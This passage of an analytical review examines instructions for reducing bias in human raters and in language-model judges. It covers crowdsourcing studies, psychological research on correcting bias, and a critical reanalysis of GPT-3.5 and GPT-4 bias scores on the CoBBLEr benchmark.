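where the average is a geometric mean. A second payment rewards accurate predictions. Suppose 40% of raters call a statement "opinionated" but the average prediction was 25%. With logarithms to base 2, that answer earns log(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.68. "Neutral", which 60% gave against a predicted 75%, earns −0.32. The less common answer pays more because it was more common than people expected.

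This scheme encourages honesty because people project their own reactions onto others. Raters who find the statement opinionated treat their reaction as evidence that others will too. They therefore expect "opinionated" to be more common than the rest of the crowd predicts, so they expect to do best by answering honestly. The proof assumes a large crowd whose members start from the same beliefs and update them by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

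The same pair of questions can also identify a correct answer that most people get wrong. Suppose a crowd is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say yes. The other 35% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also expect many people to choose Philadelphia because it is bigger. The average prediction might be 75% "yes" and 25% "no". "No" gets 10 percentage points more than predicted, so it is the "surprisingly popular" answer, and it is correct. MIT News reports that this method, developed by Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote across questions that included state capitals, general knowledge and dermatologists' diagnoses.

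If the same crowd receives the social-projection instruction, the 65% still say yes. The 35% who know the right answer expect most people to say yes, so they say yes too, and the share of wrong answers rises from 65% to 100%. The requester cannot correct this afterwards with the surprisingly popular method, because it compares raters' predictions with their own answers, which the requester did not collect.

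*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* tests a bonus called the peer truth serum as a remedy for systematic bias. Workers earn the bonus by matching another worker's answer, and it is larger when few people would be expected to give that answer. This discourages the obvious answer, which the social-projection instruction encourages. In the experiments, the bonus corrected the biases and raised accuracy by up to 80%.

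### Dissent that never reaches the requester

Unlike the Philadelphia example, many labelling tasks have no definite answer, and losing minority answers in those tasks raises a broader objection. Perspectivists hold that disagreement among raters is often information that requesters should keep. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* argues that reasonable people who fully understand a task can still disagree, which leaves no single true label to recover. Averaging then favours whichever group supplies the most raters, and the paper cites evidence that combined labels agree disproportionately with white raters.

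After a majority vote, the requester still has the individual labels, which show who disagreed. Social projection loses this information because dissenters report the answer they expect from the majority instead of their own. For example, suppose a post contains a coded insult that only members of the targeted group recognize. They would label it offensive if asked for their own judgement. If they were asked what most raters would say, however, they would correctly predict "not offensive", and the dataset would contain no sign that anyone had noticed the insult.

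The usual reply is that the value of dissenting labels depends on whether the task has a stated rule. When a guideline determines the label, a dissenting label is a mistake and removing it loses nothing of value, but without a guideline it may not be a mistake at all.

Annotation guidelines affect how much groups disagree. In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) had 1,013 people label sentences about cloning and the minimum wage under one of four definitions of an argument. Some definitions required only an opinionated claim, while others also required reasons or evidence. The disagreement between liberal and conservative men and women varied widely across definitions, and the complexity of the task did not explain the variation. A requester who sees a large gap between groups should therefore check the guideline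 before asking anyone to predict the majority's answer.

Still, the majority can be wrong even when there is a rule, and the few who apply it correctly may know that they are in the minority. The instruction is safest where a rule settles the answer, opinions pull raters in opposite directions, and raters expect most of their peers to get it right. Without a rule, its value depends on what the requester wants to know. Belief reports are a reasonable way to estimate what most people would find offensive, though raters may misjudge others as Democrats and Republicans misjudged each other. They are a poor way to find out whether a post offends the people it is about.

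A different answer format can preserve some of the disagreement. In *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers*, Chung, Song and colleagues (2019) had 1,960 workers label the emotion in ambiguous photographs of faces. They wanted to recover the whole spread of opinion, including minority answers, from as few workers as possible. The most efficient method was to ask workers to tick every label they thought others would choose. It was as accurate as the ordinary method, in which workers pick their own single best label, but needed 40% fewer workers and 21.4% less working time. Predicting others helped only in this tick-all format, but the social-projection instruction normally asks for one label.

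Ujwal Gadiraju, who co-wrote the 2019 study that introduced the instruction, has since worked on an approach that keeps the rater's viewpoint in the data. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, including Gadiraju, ask raters to reflect on how their own position shapes their judgements, and propose recording some of that information with the labels. Jakobsen and colleagues, who ran the 2024 experiments with Democrats and Republicans, suggest a simpler compromise in which raters give both their own judgement and the belief report, and a difference between the two is treated as a possible sign of bias. This keeps the dissent but doubles the number of questions, while the social-projection instruction adds only a sentence.

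## What a warning about bias does to people

Unlike a social-projection instruction, a bias-awareness instruction works only if raters correct their own judgements. In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke described what such a correction requires. They called influences that distort people's judgements against their wishes "mental contamination".

### Four conditions for a correction

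Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) restate in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* that people can correct a bias only if they are aware of it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their answers to adjust them.

A worker who opposes abortion may find nothing slanted in a statement that calls it murder. To correct for this, the worker has to suspect that agreeing with the statement affects how its wording sounds, and care more about the guideline than about the cause. The worker must also realise that agreement pushes towards "neutral", judge whether the push was strong enough to change the label and, if so, correct it. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* likewise treats motivation, awareness and skill as all necessary. It adds that people who feel their bias is justified may strengthen their negative response instead of restraining it.

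A one-sentence reminder mainly helps people notice a bias, and rarely gives them any idea of its size. Suppose raters score how neutral a statement is from 0 to 100, and warned raters take 10 points off every statement they agree with:

| Actual bias in favour of the statement | Correction | Error after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| +25 | −10 | +15 (too little correction) |
| +10 | −10 | 0 |
| +4 | −10 | −6 (too much correction) |
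| 0 | −10 | −10 (a new bias) |

If most raters guess the same correction, they also share the error that remains.

Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010) quotes Wilson and Brekke's review, in which awareness of a bias removed it in some studies, led people to correct too little or too much in others, and sometimes changed nothing. The review's example of overcorrection comes from priming, in which an idea already on people's minds affects their next judgement. People who have just been thinking about kindness usually rate a stranger as kinder. Once they realise that the idea is on their minds for an arbitrary reason, they often rate the stranger as less kind than they normally would.

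### Warnings about an irrelevant number

Wilson and colleagues tested whether warnings reduce anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen. They asked 408 students who knew little about the subject how many doctors the local phone book listed. Students in the control group saw no number beforehand and estimated 219 on average. The others first copied down a high "ID number" and said whether the number of doctors was above or below it. All these groups gave significantly higher estimates than the control group, regardless of the type or timing of the warning.

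The warnings had some effect. One group estimated 745 before hearing about anchoring. When given a chance to revise, these students lowered their estimates significantly, but not enough to remove the anchor's effect. Three other groups, who learned before answering that large numbers push estimates up, averaged 487, 539 and 501. If 745 is typical of unwarned students, the warning removed about 45% of the inflation. That figure is rough, because the differences between individual anchored groups were not significant.

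The researchers also told one group, falsely, that large numbers push estimates down. These students averaged 641, significantly more than the combined average of the three correctly informed groups. People apparently adjust in whatever direction they are told is right, so a warning with the wrong direction can make answers worse.

Motivation alone did not reduce the anchor's effect. In another experiment with 58 students, Wilson and colleagues offered some of them dinner for two as a prize for the most accurate estimate of the number of doctors. The anchor affected these students as much as it did those whose prize depended on a different question.

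Opinion bias should be easier to correct than anchoring in one respect. People usually know their own view on abortion and can work out which way it would bias a label, whereas they can't sense an ID number influencing their estimate. This may be why the 2019 awareness reminder reportedly worked, even though workers still had to guess how strongly their views affected their labels.

### The bias blind spot

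People tend to believe that they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. Wilson and colleagues asked students how much the ID number had influenced them and how much it had influenced others, on a scale where 5 meant no effect. The students gave themselves 5.23 and others 5.53, a significant difference. The type of warning changed their ratings of others but not of themselves. Students who reported no effect on their own answers still estimated 365 doctors, compared with 219 in the control group.

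A rater with this blind spot can read a warning, agree with it and still not correct their judgments. Trying harder may reinforce the blind spot. Students who could win a prize on the doctor question thought the anchor had influenced them less than it had influenced others, although their estimates were just as inflated.

One possible remedy is to show people their own errors. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* cites an argument that decision-makers may not recognise their fallibility until they experience it themselves, so they need training as well as awareness. The paper itself reports that awareness training helped counter the tendency to keep a belief after its source has been retracted.

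### An hour of diversity training

Chang, Milkman and colleagues tested a much fuller intervention than a warning in *The mixed effects of online diversity training* (2019). A large global organisation invited 10,983 salaried employees to take an online course, and 3,016 of them, from 63 countries, joined the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned them to a course on gender bias, a course on bias in general, or a similar-looking course on active listening and psychological safety. The typical employee spent 68 minutes on the course.

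The two bias courses covered most of what Wilson and Brekke's account requires. Employees learned how stereotypes affect decisions at work and took a test of their own associations between gender and careers, with feedback. They then practised ways of overcoming stereotypes in workplace scenarios. Chang and colleagues surveyed attitudes at the end of the course and later recorded what employees did in real company programmes with no visible link to it. The table shows the effect of the bias courses on outcomes concerning women, compared with the control course:

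| Outcome | When | Effect | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for women | End of course | +0.149 standard deviations | < 0.001 |
| Admitting that one's own gender bias matches other people's | End of course | +0.217 standard deviations | < 0.001 |
| Intention to behave inclusively | End of course | +0.147 standard deviations | 0.001 |
| Women chosen for informal mentoring, per employee | 3 weeks after recruitment closed | +0.003 | 0.914 |
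| Women nominated for excellence, per employee | About 6 weeks after | +0.002 | 0.687 |
| Willingness to phone a new female hire rather than a male one | 14 weeks after | +0.047 | 0.234 |

The training narrowed employees' bias blind spot, at least by their own reports, but had no significant overall effect on how they treated women. The attitude results may be too favourable, because employees answered the survey right after the training and could guess which answers it encouraged.

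Some groups did change their behaviour. Women in the United States who took a bias course chose more women for mentoring, about one extra for every five participants. But an exploratory analysis suggested that they mainly used the mentoring programme to approach senior colleagues of either sex, which looks more like seeking opportunities than correcting a bias. US employees who took the training also nominated slightly more racial-minority colleagues for excellence (p = 0.039), and the increase came from nominations by minority employees. The groups that had been less supportive of women changed their attitudes most and their behaviour least.

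A labelling warning has two advantages over this course. Raters read it minutes rather than weeks before they judge, and they have a guideline to correct towards, while employees have no such standard for choosing which colleague to invite for coffee.

### Warnings compared with procedures

Axt, Yang and Deshpande (2022), in *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, compared warnings with other remedies on a task much closer to labelling. In two experiments with 6,292 participants in total, people accepted or rejected 64 applicants to an imaginary honour society. Each application showed a photograph, two grade averages, an interview score and the quality of a recommendation letter. Good-looking applicants were no better qualified than the others, but raters tended to hold them to a lower standard.

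Before starting, participants received one of six interventions or none. The table shows how much stricter they were with less attractive applicants, in standard deviations, and how many of their decisions were correct. Each cell gives the figure for unpaid volunteers first, then the figure for paid participants.

| Intervention | Extra height of the bar | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 / 0.16 | 67.5% / 66.3% |
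| Warning that researchers would check for errors | 0.14 / 0.16 | 67.3% / 65.9% |
| Short lesson on confirmation bias | 0.13 / 0.11 | 68.1% / 66.5% |
| Writing down the criteria in advance | 0.08 / 0.11 | 67.1% / 66.7% |
| Charity donation for the most accurate | 0.12 / 0.12 | 67.7% / 66.9% |
| Plan to ignore the applicant's face | 0.01 / 0.07 | 67.6% / 66.4% |
| Four-second wait before answering | 0.21 / 0.19 | 69.4% / 69.1% |

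Only the plan to ignore faces and the wait made a significant difference in both experiments. The plan reduced favouritism, while the wait reduced errors but did not make raters' standards more equal. Both interventions gave raters something specific to do or changed the page. The accountability warning and the lesson on confirmation bias, which left raters to work out how to correct their own bias, had no significant effect.

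Lack of goodwill does not explain the problem, since 94% of the volunteers wanted to treat both groups equally and 83% believed they had. Axt and colleagues also asked 902 other people to predict which interventions would work. Fewer than 1% picked the two that did, and about half or more expected the lesson on confirmation bias to help. Raters who notice their bias may therefore still choose an ineffective way to correct it.

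In *Investigating Workplace Investigators*, MacLean and Schael gave professional investigators and students biasing background information, then had them read a witness statement. Participants who separated the witness's opinions from potential facts before judging the statement misclassified fewer opinions than those who did so after judging it.

### Other people's views and accountability

A co-worker who disagrees might expose a bias that a rater cannot see alone. Duan, Ho and Yin (2020) tested this on Mechanical Turk in *Does Exposure to Diverse Perspectives Mitigate Biases in Crowdwork?*, letting pairs of workers see each other's answers and discuss each item for up to two minutes. In one experiment, 392 workers sorted computer-generated faces into two styles. Some had learned to notice skin colour and others hair colour. Workers paired with someone who had learned to notice the other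 feature were slightly more accurate than those working alone (p = 0.057), but no more accurate than workers whose partner had learned to notice the same feature (p = 0.956).

In the other experiment, 331 liberal and conservative workers sorted political statements into facts and opinions. Accuracy did not differ significantly between workers who worked alone, with a political ally or with an opponent (p = 0.193). The pairs exchanged fewer than three messages per statement on average and never learned who was right. Under these conditions, workers who disagree can each easily conclude that the other is wrong. Duan and colleagues measured bias only by accuracy, so they would have missed a fall in partisan errors if other errors had replaced them.

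*PairWise*, by Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, presents a system that adds accountability. Two workers label the same social-media post side by side, and each sees the other's mouse movements, answers and political orientation. The design draws on research suggesting that people control their biases better when they answer to someone they know of and accept as entitled to judge them. The anonymous check in the honour-society experiments hardly met those conditions, so its failure does not rule out that PairWise could work. The planned experiment included a comparison with a non-social remedy based on the 2019 crowdsourcing study, but the evaluation was still in progress and the paper gives no results. Showing workers each other's answers risks the bandwagon effect that Eickhoff measured.

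Requesters can instead have people with different views work separately, then combine their answers. In *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) had workers label social-media posts as political or not, then pooled their answers in teams of two or three. Majority voting brought no clear gain. When a post counted as political if any team member labeled it so, politically mixed teams had more than twice the odds of a correct result.

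That finding needs caution. If one "yes" is enough for a team to label a post political, teams should catch at least as many political posts as a typical worker does, yet the paper reports that they caught 35–41%, compared with 67–69% for individuals. The sample size is also unclear, because the paper reports 468 participants but at most 437 of its 627 recruits could have consented.

*The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement* (Duan, Ho and Yin, 2022) compared seven page designs for a task in which workers predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Six designs prompted workers to reconsider or gave them feedback, and the seventh was a plain page. Across two experiments with 949 and 910 workers, the designs had no significant effect on accuracy, but they did change how harsh the workers were. In the first experiment, workers who had to reconsider each case for at least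 15 seconds predicted reoffending less often than those with the plain page (p = 0.049), but were no more accurate.

One design targeted racial bias directly by asking workers to judge an identical defendant of the other race before giving their final answer, but it did not make judgements significantly fairer. On 17 cases where Black and white raters had earlier disagreed sharply, judgements were fairest among workers who saw a prediction from a statistical model built to have similar false-alarm rates for both races. These workers treated Black and white defendants more alike than did workers who had considered the other-race defendant, although Duan and colleagues do not report a significant advantage over the plain page. Unlike a bare warning, the prediction gave workers a specific answer to move towards.

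Task design also affected reflective workers more. In the first experiment, it changed how harshly workers rated if they scored high on a test of deliberate thinking (p < 0.001), but not if they scored low (p = 0.688). A warning that relies on self-examination may likewise fail to influence the raters who answer fastest.

### Questions for the requester

Draws, Rieger and colleagues, in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, put the burden on the requester instead of the worker. They adapted a 12-question checklist for business decisions by Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony. Each question covers one bias, and the requester answers it, ideally before collecting any data. For instance:

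- Could workers be swayed by how much they like the items?
- Might they fix on a reference point, such as the first item they see?
- Could they overestimate their ability to do the task?
- Do they have reason to fear that they won't get paid fairly?

When an answer reveals a risk, the requester can measure the bias, redesign the task or document the problem for later users of the data. Draws and colleagues give the example of workers judging whether products are relevant to a search for "paella pan". A requester who suspects that workers favour brands they like can ask them how much they like each product, then test whether those ratings predict the relevance labels.

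A requester who compares hundreds of labels can estimate the direction and size of a bias that no single worker can see. The requester can then change the task page, which, unlike a warning, doesn't rely on workers' self-control. But the requester has to look for the bias first. Draws and colleagues reviewed three years of crowdsourcing studies from a leading conference and found that cognitive biases could have affected the vast majority, but few researchers had assessed or reported them.

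### Predictions for a one-sentence warning

Wilson and Brekke's conditions apply to any rater, human or model, and lead to predictions that a requester can test. A warning should work better when raters can tell which way the bias pushes them. Raters who know their own opinion can tell this from "Your opinion may affect your answer", but raters comparing two answers cannot tell from "Beware of order bias" whether to be more suspicious of the first or the second. Naming the direction should produce a larger correction, but also more overcorrection among raters who never had the bias. A fair test therefore needs items on which the bias is absent or runs the other way.

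Warned raters may also become stricter or more lenient with every statement. If they start calling more statements "opinionated", they may be less biased or just more suspicious of every statement. A smaller gap between supporters' and opponents' ratings would be better evidence that the bias has shrunk. Asking raters whether they avoided the bias is unreliable, because biased raters often say that they did.

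A sentence that tells raters what to do, such as "decide whether the wording is slanted before you consider whether you agree", should work better than one of the same length that only names a bias. Neither will help raters who cannot make the correction, even if they understand the warning well.

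## The two instructions rewritten as prompts

Sumita and colleagues were the first to try both the social-projection and the awareness instruction on language models. They conclude in their abstract that social projection "has little effect", while awareness helps models reduce the biases and respond more rationally. Some of their scores support the claim about awareness. But their claim about social projection leaves out a very large change in the wrong direction on one test.

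Prompts for model judges already included warnings about bias. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) reproduces one from RewardBench, a collection of paired answers for testing judges. The warning told the judge to "avoid any position biases" and not to let the length of the answers affect the verdict. Sumita and colleagues scored the same models with and without the extra sentence, a comparison that such prompts usually lack.

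They tested two OpenAI models, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 (GPT-3.5 below) and gpt-4-1106-preview (GPT-4 below), a preview of GPT-4 Turbo. They set the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, to 0. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of 26 March 2026 for GPT-4 and 28 September 2026 for GPT-3.5, so other researchers can no longer simply rerun the experiment.

### Fifty questions and 6,000 pairs

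The test material comes from CoBBLEr, a benchmark that Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, built to measure six biases in model raters. It has 50 questions. Half come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and half from a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether Queen Elizabeth I read the works of Jean-Paul Sartre. (She died in 1603 and he was born in 1905.)

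Koo and colleagues had language models answer every question, then had each model judge the answers in pairs. The prompt shows the question, a reference answer and the two candidates, labelled "System Star" and "System Square". The model must choose the more coherent candidate, where "coherent" means correct in content and in line with the question and the reference. It must name the better system in a fixed format, without explanation.

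With answers from 16 systems, each question gives 120 pairs (16 × 15 ÷ 2), so 50 questions give 6,000. Sumita and colleagues had the model judge each pair twice, for a total of 12,000 judgements for each bias.

### How CoBBLEr plants and scores each bias

CoBBLEr deals mostly with presentation bias. Three of its six tests add something to the basic prompt, and the other three only check the verdicts for patterns. The last column gives the score that Koo and colleagues calculated for a rater who chooses at random.

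| Bias | What the rater sees | What counts as biased | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The same two answers in both orders | Choosing the first position both times, or the second both times | 0.24 first, 0.25 second |
| Compassion fade | Real model names instead of "System Star" and "System Square" | The same two counts, compared with those for anonymous answers | 0.24 first, 0.25 second |
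| Egocentric | One answer that the rater itself wrote | Choosing its own answer | 0.24 |
| Salience (also called verbosity) | Answers of different lengths | Choosing the longer answer more than half the time, or the shorter | 0.50 |
| Bandwagon | A sentence stating that 85% of people believe one system is better | Choosing that system | 0.25 |
| Attentional | An irrelevant sentence about one system, such as that it likes apples and oranges | Choosing that system, or giving far fewer valid answers | 0.25 |

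"Compassion fade" is an odd label for the second test. In psychology, the term means that people feel less empathy as the number of people in need grows. Koo and colleagues use it for a test of whether a recognisable name changes a verdict.

The 0.25 for the bandwagon test also needs explaining, because someone tossing a coin would pick the named answer half the time. Koo and colleagues describe showing their human raters each pair twice, with the majority cue moved to the other answer the second time. The figure makes sense if a pair counts only when the rater follows the cue both times. A rater who judges purely on quality picks the same answer both times, so they agree with the cue only once and score zero.

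Sumita and colleagues changed the majority cue to give a figure between 60% and 90% instead of always 85%. They also rebuilt CoBBLEr's egocentric test. In Koo and colleagues' results, GPT-4 preferred its own anonymous answers 78% of the time, but a strong model may write better answers than most other models. Sumita and colleagues instead put the tag "(You)" on either answer, whoever wrote it, so a preference for the tagged answer can't come from its quality. However, this test measures how a model reacts to a tag, and a model could ignore the tag while still favouring text in its own style.

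The length score has a similar flaw, which the changes do not address. Longer answers may be better, as Koo and colleagues acknowledge, so the ideal score need not be 0.50. They also exclude pairs on which the rater chose by position before they score length, so an instruction that changes how often a rater chooses by position also changes which pairs enter the length score.

### One order score by hand

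Order bias shows how much the choice of score matters. Suppose a model judges all 6,000 pairs in both orders, with these invented results:

- On 900 pairs it chooses whichever answer comes first, both times.
- On 300 pairs it chooses whichever answer comes second, both times.
- On 4,800 pairs it chooses the same answer in both orders.

The first-position score is 900 ÷ 6,000 = 0.15 and the second-position score is 300 ÷ 6,000 = 0.05. Their sum is the total inconsistency, 0.20, which is the share of pairs on which swapping the answers changed the winner. Subtracting the second score from the first gives a lean of 0.10 towards the first position.

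Now suppose the 1,200 inconsistent pairs split 600 each way. The lean falls to zero, but a swap still changes the winner on one pair in five, so the model is no more reliable than before. A requester who checked only the lean would wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

Real judges show the same gap. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of model judges in several languages, judges saw each pair of answers in both orders. They chose whichever answer came first both times on 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times on 4.2%. They kept the same verdict after the swap on only 64.8% of comparisons.

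The formulas that Sumita and colleagues give for order bias and compassion fade match only if "first response" means different things in each. It could mean whichever answer is in the first position, which changes when the answers swap places, or one particular answer, wherever it appears. Choosing the "first response" both before and after the swap suggests bias if the term refers to the position, and consistency if it refers to the particular answer. Anyone reusing the formulas has to settle the meaning before comparing the two scores.

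The same question applies to Koo and colleagues' results for compassion fade. With real names shown, GPT-4 scored 0.46 for the first position and 0.33 for the second. If both figures count choices by position, GPT-4 was inconsistent on 79% of pairs, far worse than the 49% for random choice and its own 23% with anonymous answers. The names may have had that effect, which is how Koo and colleagues read the scores. But 79% would be an ordinary rate for choosing the same answer in both orders, so the result is worth checking.

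### What the models did before anyone tried to correct them

Koo and colleagues tested 16 models and measured four of the biases in Mechanical Turk workers, with 75 workers for each experiment. The table shows the two models closest to those in the 2024 experiment. Where a cell has two numbers, they are for the first and second positions, in that order.

| Bias | Random choice | People | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
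|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.20 (the worse of the two) | 0.38 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.06 |
| Compassion fade | 0.24 / 0.25 | not tested | 0.41 / 0.25 | 0.46 / 0.33 |
| Egocentric, anonymous answers | 0.24 | not tested | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Salience | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Bandwagon | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Attentional | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The models differed most in how often they followed the majority cue. ChatGPT followed it on 86% of comparisons and GPT-4 on none. People followed it on 47%, also well above chance, which fits Eickhoff's finding that workers' accuracy fell when the page showed earlier votes.

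Koo and colleagues then changed the cue to claim that 0% of people preferred the named system. ChatGPT's score dropped from 0.86 to 0.00, so the percentage affected its choices. The score of Vicuna, a smaller open model, fell only from 0.81 to 0.79, apparently because the mention of people preferring a system influenced it much more than the percentage did. When the percentage varied at random between 50% and 85%, ChatGPT followed the cue in 70% of comparisons and GPT-4 in 6%.

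Without any added sentence, GPT-3.5 scored 0.524 on the bandwagon test in the 2024 experiment, and GPT-4 scored 0.214. In CoBBLEr, ChatGPT scored 0.86 and GPT-4 scored 0.00. The model versions, the percentages and the temperature (1 in CoBBLEr, 0 in 2024) all differed, and any of them could explain the gaps. The baselines differ between the studies by about as much as a typical instruction changes a score, so it would be a mistake to treat either set of scores as a fixed property of "GPT-3.5" or "GPT-4".

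### Results on the bandwagon test

Sumita and colleagues compared the two added sentences with the plain prompt and with a prompt in which they asked the model for its reasons. A lower score means the model followed the majority cue less often. The percentages show the change from the plain prompt.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Change | GPT-4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.524 | | 0.214 | |
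| Social projection (SoPro) | 0.955 | +82% | 0.255 | +19% |
| Awareness (AwaRe) | 0.260 | −50% | 0.142 | −34% |
| Asked for reasons | 0.368 | −30% | 0.165 | −23% |

AwaRe did well here, halving GPT-3.5's score and cutting GPT-4's by a third. On both models it beat asking for reasons, which makes the model write more. This is the experiment's best evidence for an instruction that adds only a sentence to the prompt.

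SoPro had the opposite effect on both models. With it, GPT-3.5 followed the cue almost every time, probably because the cue states what the model is told to predict. Its score of 0.955 is about the same as the 0.95 scored by MPT, a small model that was the most influenced by the cue in CoBBLEr.

A later experiment gives some support to asking for reasons. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) inserted a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer, then tested Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode off and on. Its average consistency rose from 86.55% to 91.77% when it reasoned before the verdict. This measure differs from the bandwagon score, but the direction is the same. Reasoning took the model roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation, depending on the type of question.

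### Mixed results on the other biases

SoPro's clearest success was reducing egocentric bias in GPT-3.5. Asking the model what others would choose may make it rely less on the "(You)" tag, but the experiment cannot test this explanation.

In the verbosity test, AwaRe reduced the bias in GPT-4 but increased it in GPT-3.5. A requester who had tested the sentence on one model and then switched to the other would have been misled about its effect, even though both models came from the same company and answered the same questions.

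GPT-4's order bias did not really improve either. AwaRe left total inconsistency at about 0.15, so swapping the answers still changed the winner on roughly 900 of 6,000 pairs, and the lean towards the second answer grew from 0.028 to 0.067. The stronger lean is slightly worse for a requester who shows each pair only once, because errors that favour the same position do not cancel out across many pairs.

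In their results, Sumita and colleagues report no significant changes in GPT-3.5's order bias, but in their discussion they describe AwaRe as effective against it.

Their overall verdict is therefore too simple. AwaRe clearly helped with the majority cue, but its effect on length bias depended on the model, and it did little or nothing about order bias. SoPro had "little effect" only if the gains and losses are averaged, and that average is not much use to someone whose prompt mentions what other people prefer.

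### Answers that don't count as answers

A model sometimes repeats the prompt, refuses to choose or declares a tie instead of naming a winner, which leaves no verdict to record. In the attentional-bias test, 71% of GPT-3.5's answers were valid with the plain prompt and 47% with SoPro.

Such a drop in valid answers can make a model look less biased. Suppose 30% of a model's valid answers favour the system in the irrelevant sentence, with or without the instruction. If the score is a share of all answers, it falls from 0.30 × 0.71 = 0.213 to 0.30 × 0.47 = 0.141. The bias appears to shrink by a third, although the model is just as easy to distract and now fails to give a valid answer more than half the time.

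Invalid answers have a larger effect on scores that need two valid verdicts on the same pair. If invalid answers occurred independently, the share of pairs with two valid verdicts would fall from 50% (0.71²) to 22% (0.47²). Leaving out the incomplete pairs avoids the false improvement, but the remaining pairs may be the easy ones.

Koo and colleagues treat a marked fall in valid answers as itself a sign of distraction. By that standard, SoPro's result on this test is bad regardless of the score. ChatGPT gave valid answers 99% of the time on each of the four tests for which they published validity rates, including the attentional test. They used software that controls the form of a model's output, which may explain why GPT-3.5 did so much worse in 2024.

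Sumita and colleagues do not report validity for the other five biases, so some of the low scores for those biases may reflect missing verdicts rather than better ones. This objection does not apply to the bandwagon score of 0.955, because a model can hardly follow the cue that often without answering.

### How large a change could be chance

Sumita and colleagues give no significance tests. Their 12,000 judgements are weaker evidence than the number suggests, because they all come from 50 questions and 16 systems, and a model that misjudges one answer may misjudge it in all 15 of that answer's pairings.

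This rough calculation assumes that each pair yields one bandwagon result. If all 6,000 pairs were independent, the standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of the difference between GPT-4's scores of 0.214 and 0.255 would be about 0.008. The gap of 0.041 would be about five times that, too large to put down to luck. At the other extreme, if all the pairs from a question behaved alike, there would effectively be only 50 observations. The standard error would be about 0.08, and the gap could easily be noise.

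The true figure lies somewhere between these two. Even on the pessimistic assumption, GPT-3.5's jump to 0.955 is more than five standard errors and its fall to 0.260 with AwaRe is nearly three, so both are convincing. GPT-4's changes are all 0.072 or smaller, and are convincing only if the pairs are fairly independent. Koo and colleagues tested their order scores against random choice and found nearly all of them significant, but they note that the large sample makes the p-values extremely small.

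Even at temperature 0, a model may change its verdict when it receives the same prompt again. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured this by sending each original prompt twice. They then calculated:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by plain repetition

When one set of everyday questions was repeated, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed about 4% of its verdicts and GPT-4o about 5%. If a majority cue changes 13 verdicts in 100 and repetition alone changes 4, the cue accounts for 9. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel in a score like CoBBLEr's, but without repeats, researchers cannot tell how much of a small difference comes from the instruction.

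### No answer key

CoBBLEr does not record which answer in a pair is better, so the experiment measured consistency but not accuracy.

Lukassen and colleagues show that a judge can be consistent without agreeing with the answer key. On their everyday questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated 96% of its verdicts but picked the preferred answer only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. A requester who checked only the judge's consistency would have missed this. The key may be partly at fault, since some of the rejected answers may be as good as the preferred ones.

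The bandwagon score has a further blind spot, because it counts only verdicts that follow the cue. Take 100 pairs, each shown twice with the cue on a different answer each time:

| Verdicts on the pair | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue both times | 50 | 15 |
| Goes against the cue both times | 0 | 35 |
| Chooses the same answer both times | 50 | 50 |
| **Bandwagon score** | **0.50** | **0.15** |

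In this invented case the score falls by 70%, yet the cue still determines the choice in half the pairs, because the warning has only made the model go against the majority on some of them. Wilson and Brekke described this overcorrection in people, and AwaRe's good bandwagon results cannot rule it out. Reporting the middle row as well as the first would show whether this has happened, and would need no new judgements. Later tests of warnings, including *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), mostly measure accuracy instead.

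### One wording on two old models

Sumita and colleagues tried only one wording of each instruction. Desai and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt can shift labels unpredictably, and their warning applies here too. Testing several paraphrases of each instruction would have shown whether AwaRe's advantage over SoPro came from the idea or from the wording. A different phrasing might also have avoided the failure on GPT-3.5's verbosity.

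Koo and colleagues made one check of this kind on the judging question itself, asking eight models to consider accuracy, factuality and helpfulness as well as coherence. ChatGPT's first-position score rose from 0.38 to 0.45 and Vicuna's from 0.32 to 0.52, while GPT-4's fell from 0.17 to 0.14. The overall results changed little, but these shifts are similar in size to several of the effects that the 2024 experiment attributes to an instruction.

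The biases have also changed since then. Lukassen and colleagues ran similar tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and five judges from 2026. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 for GPT-4o and at most 6 for the newer judges. They call a judge biased only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the excess is above 5 in 100. By that rule, none of the five newer judges was biased by answer order, a majority cue or model names.

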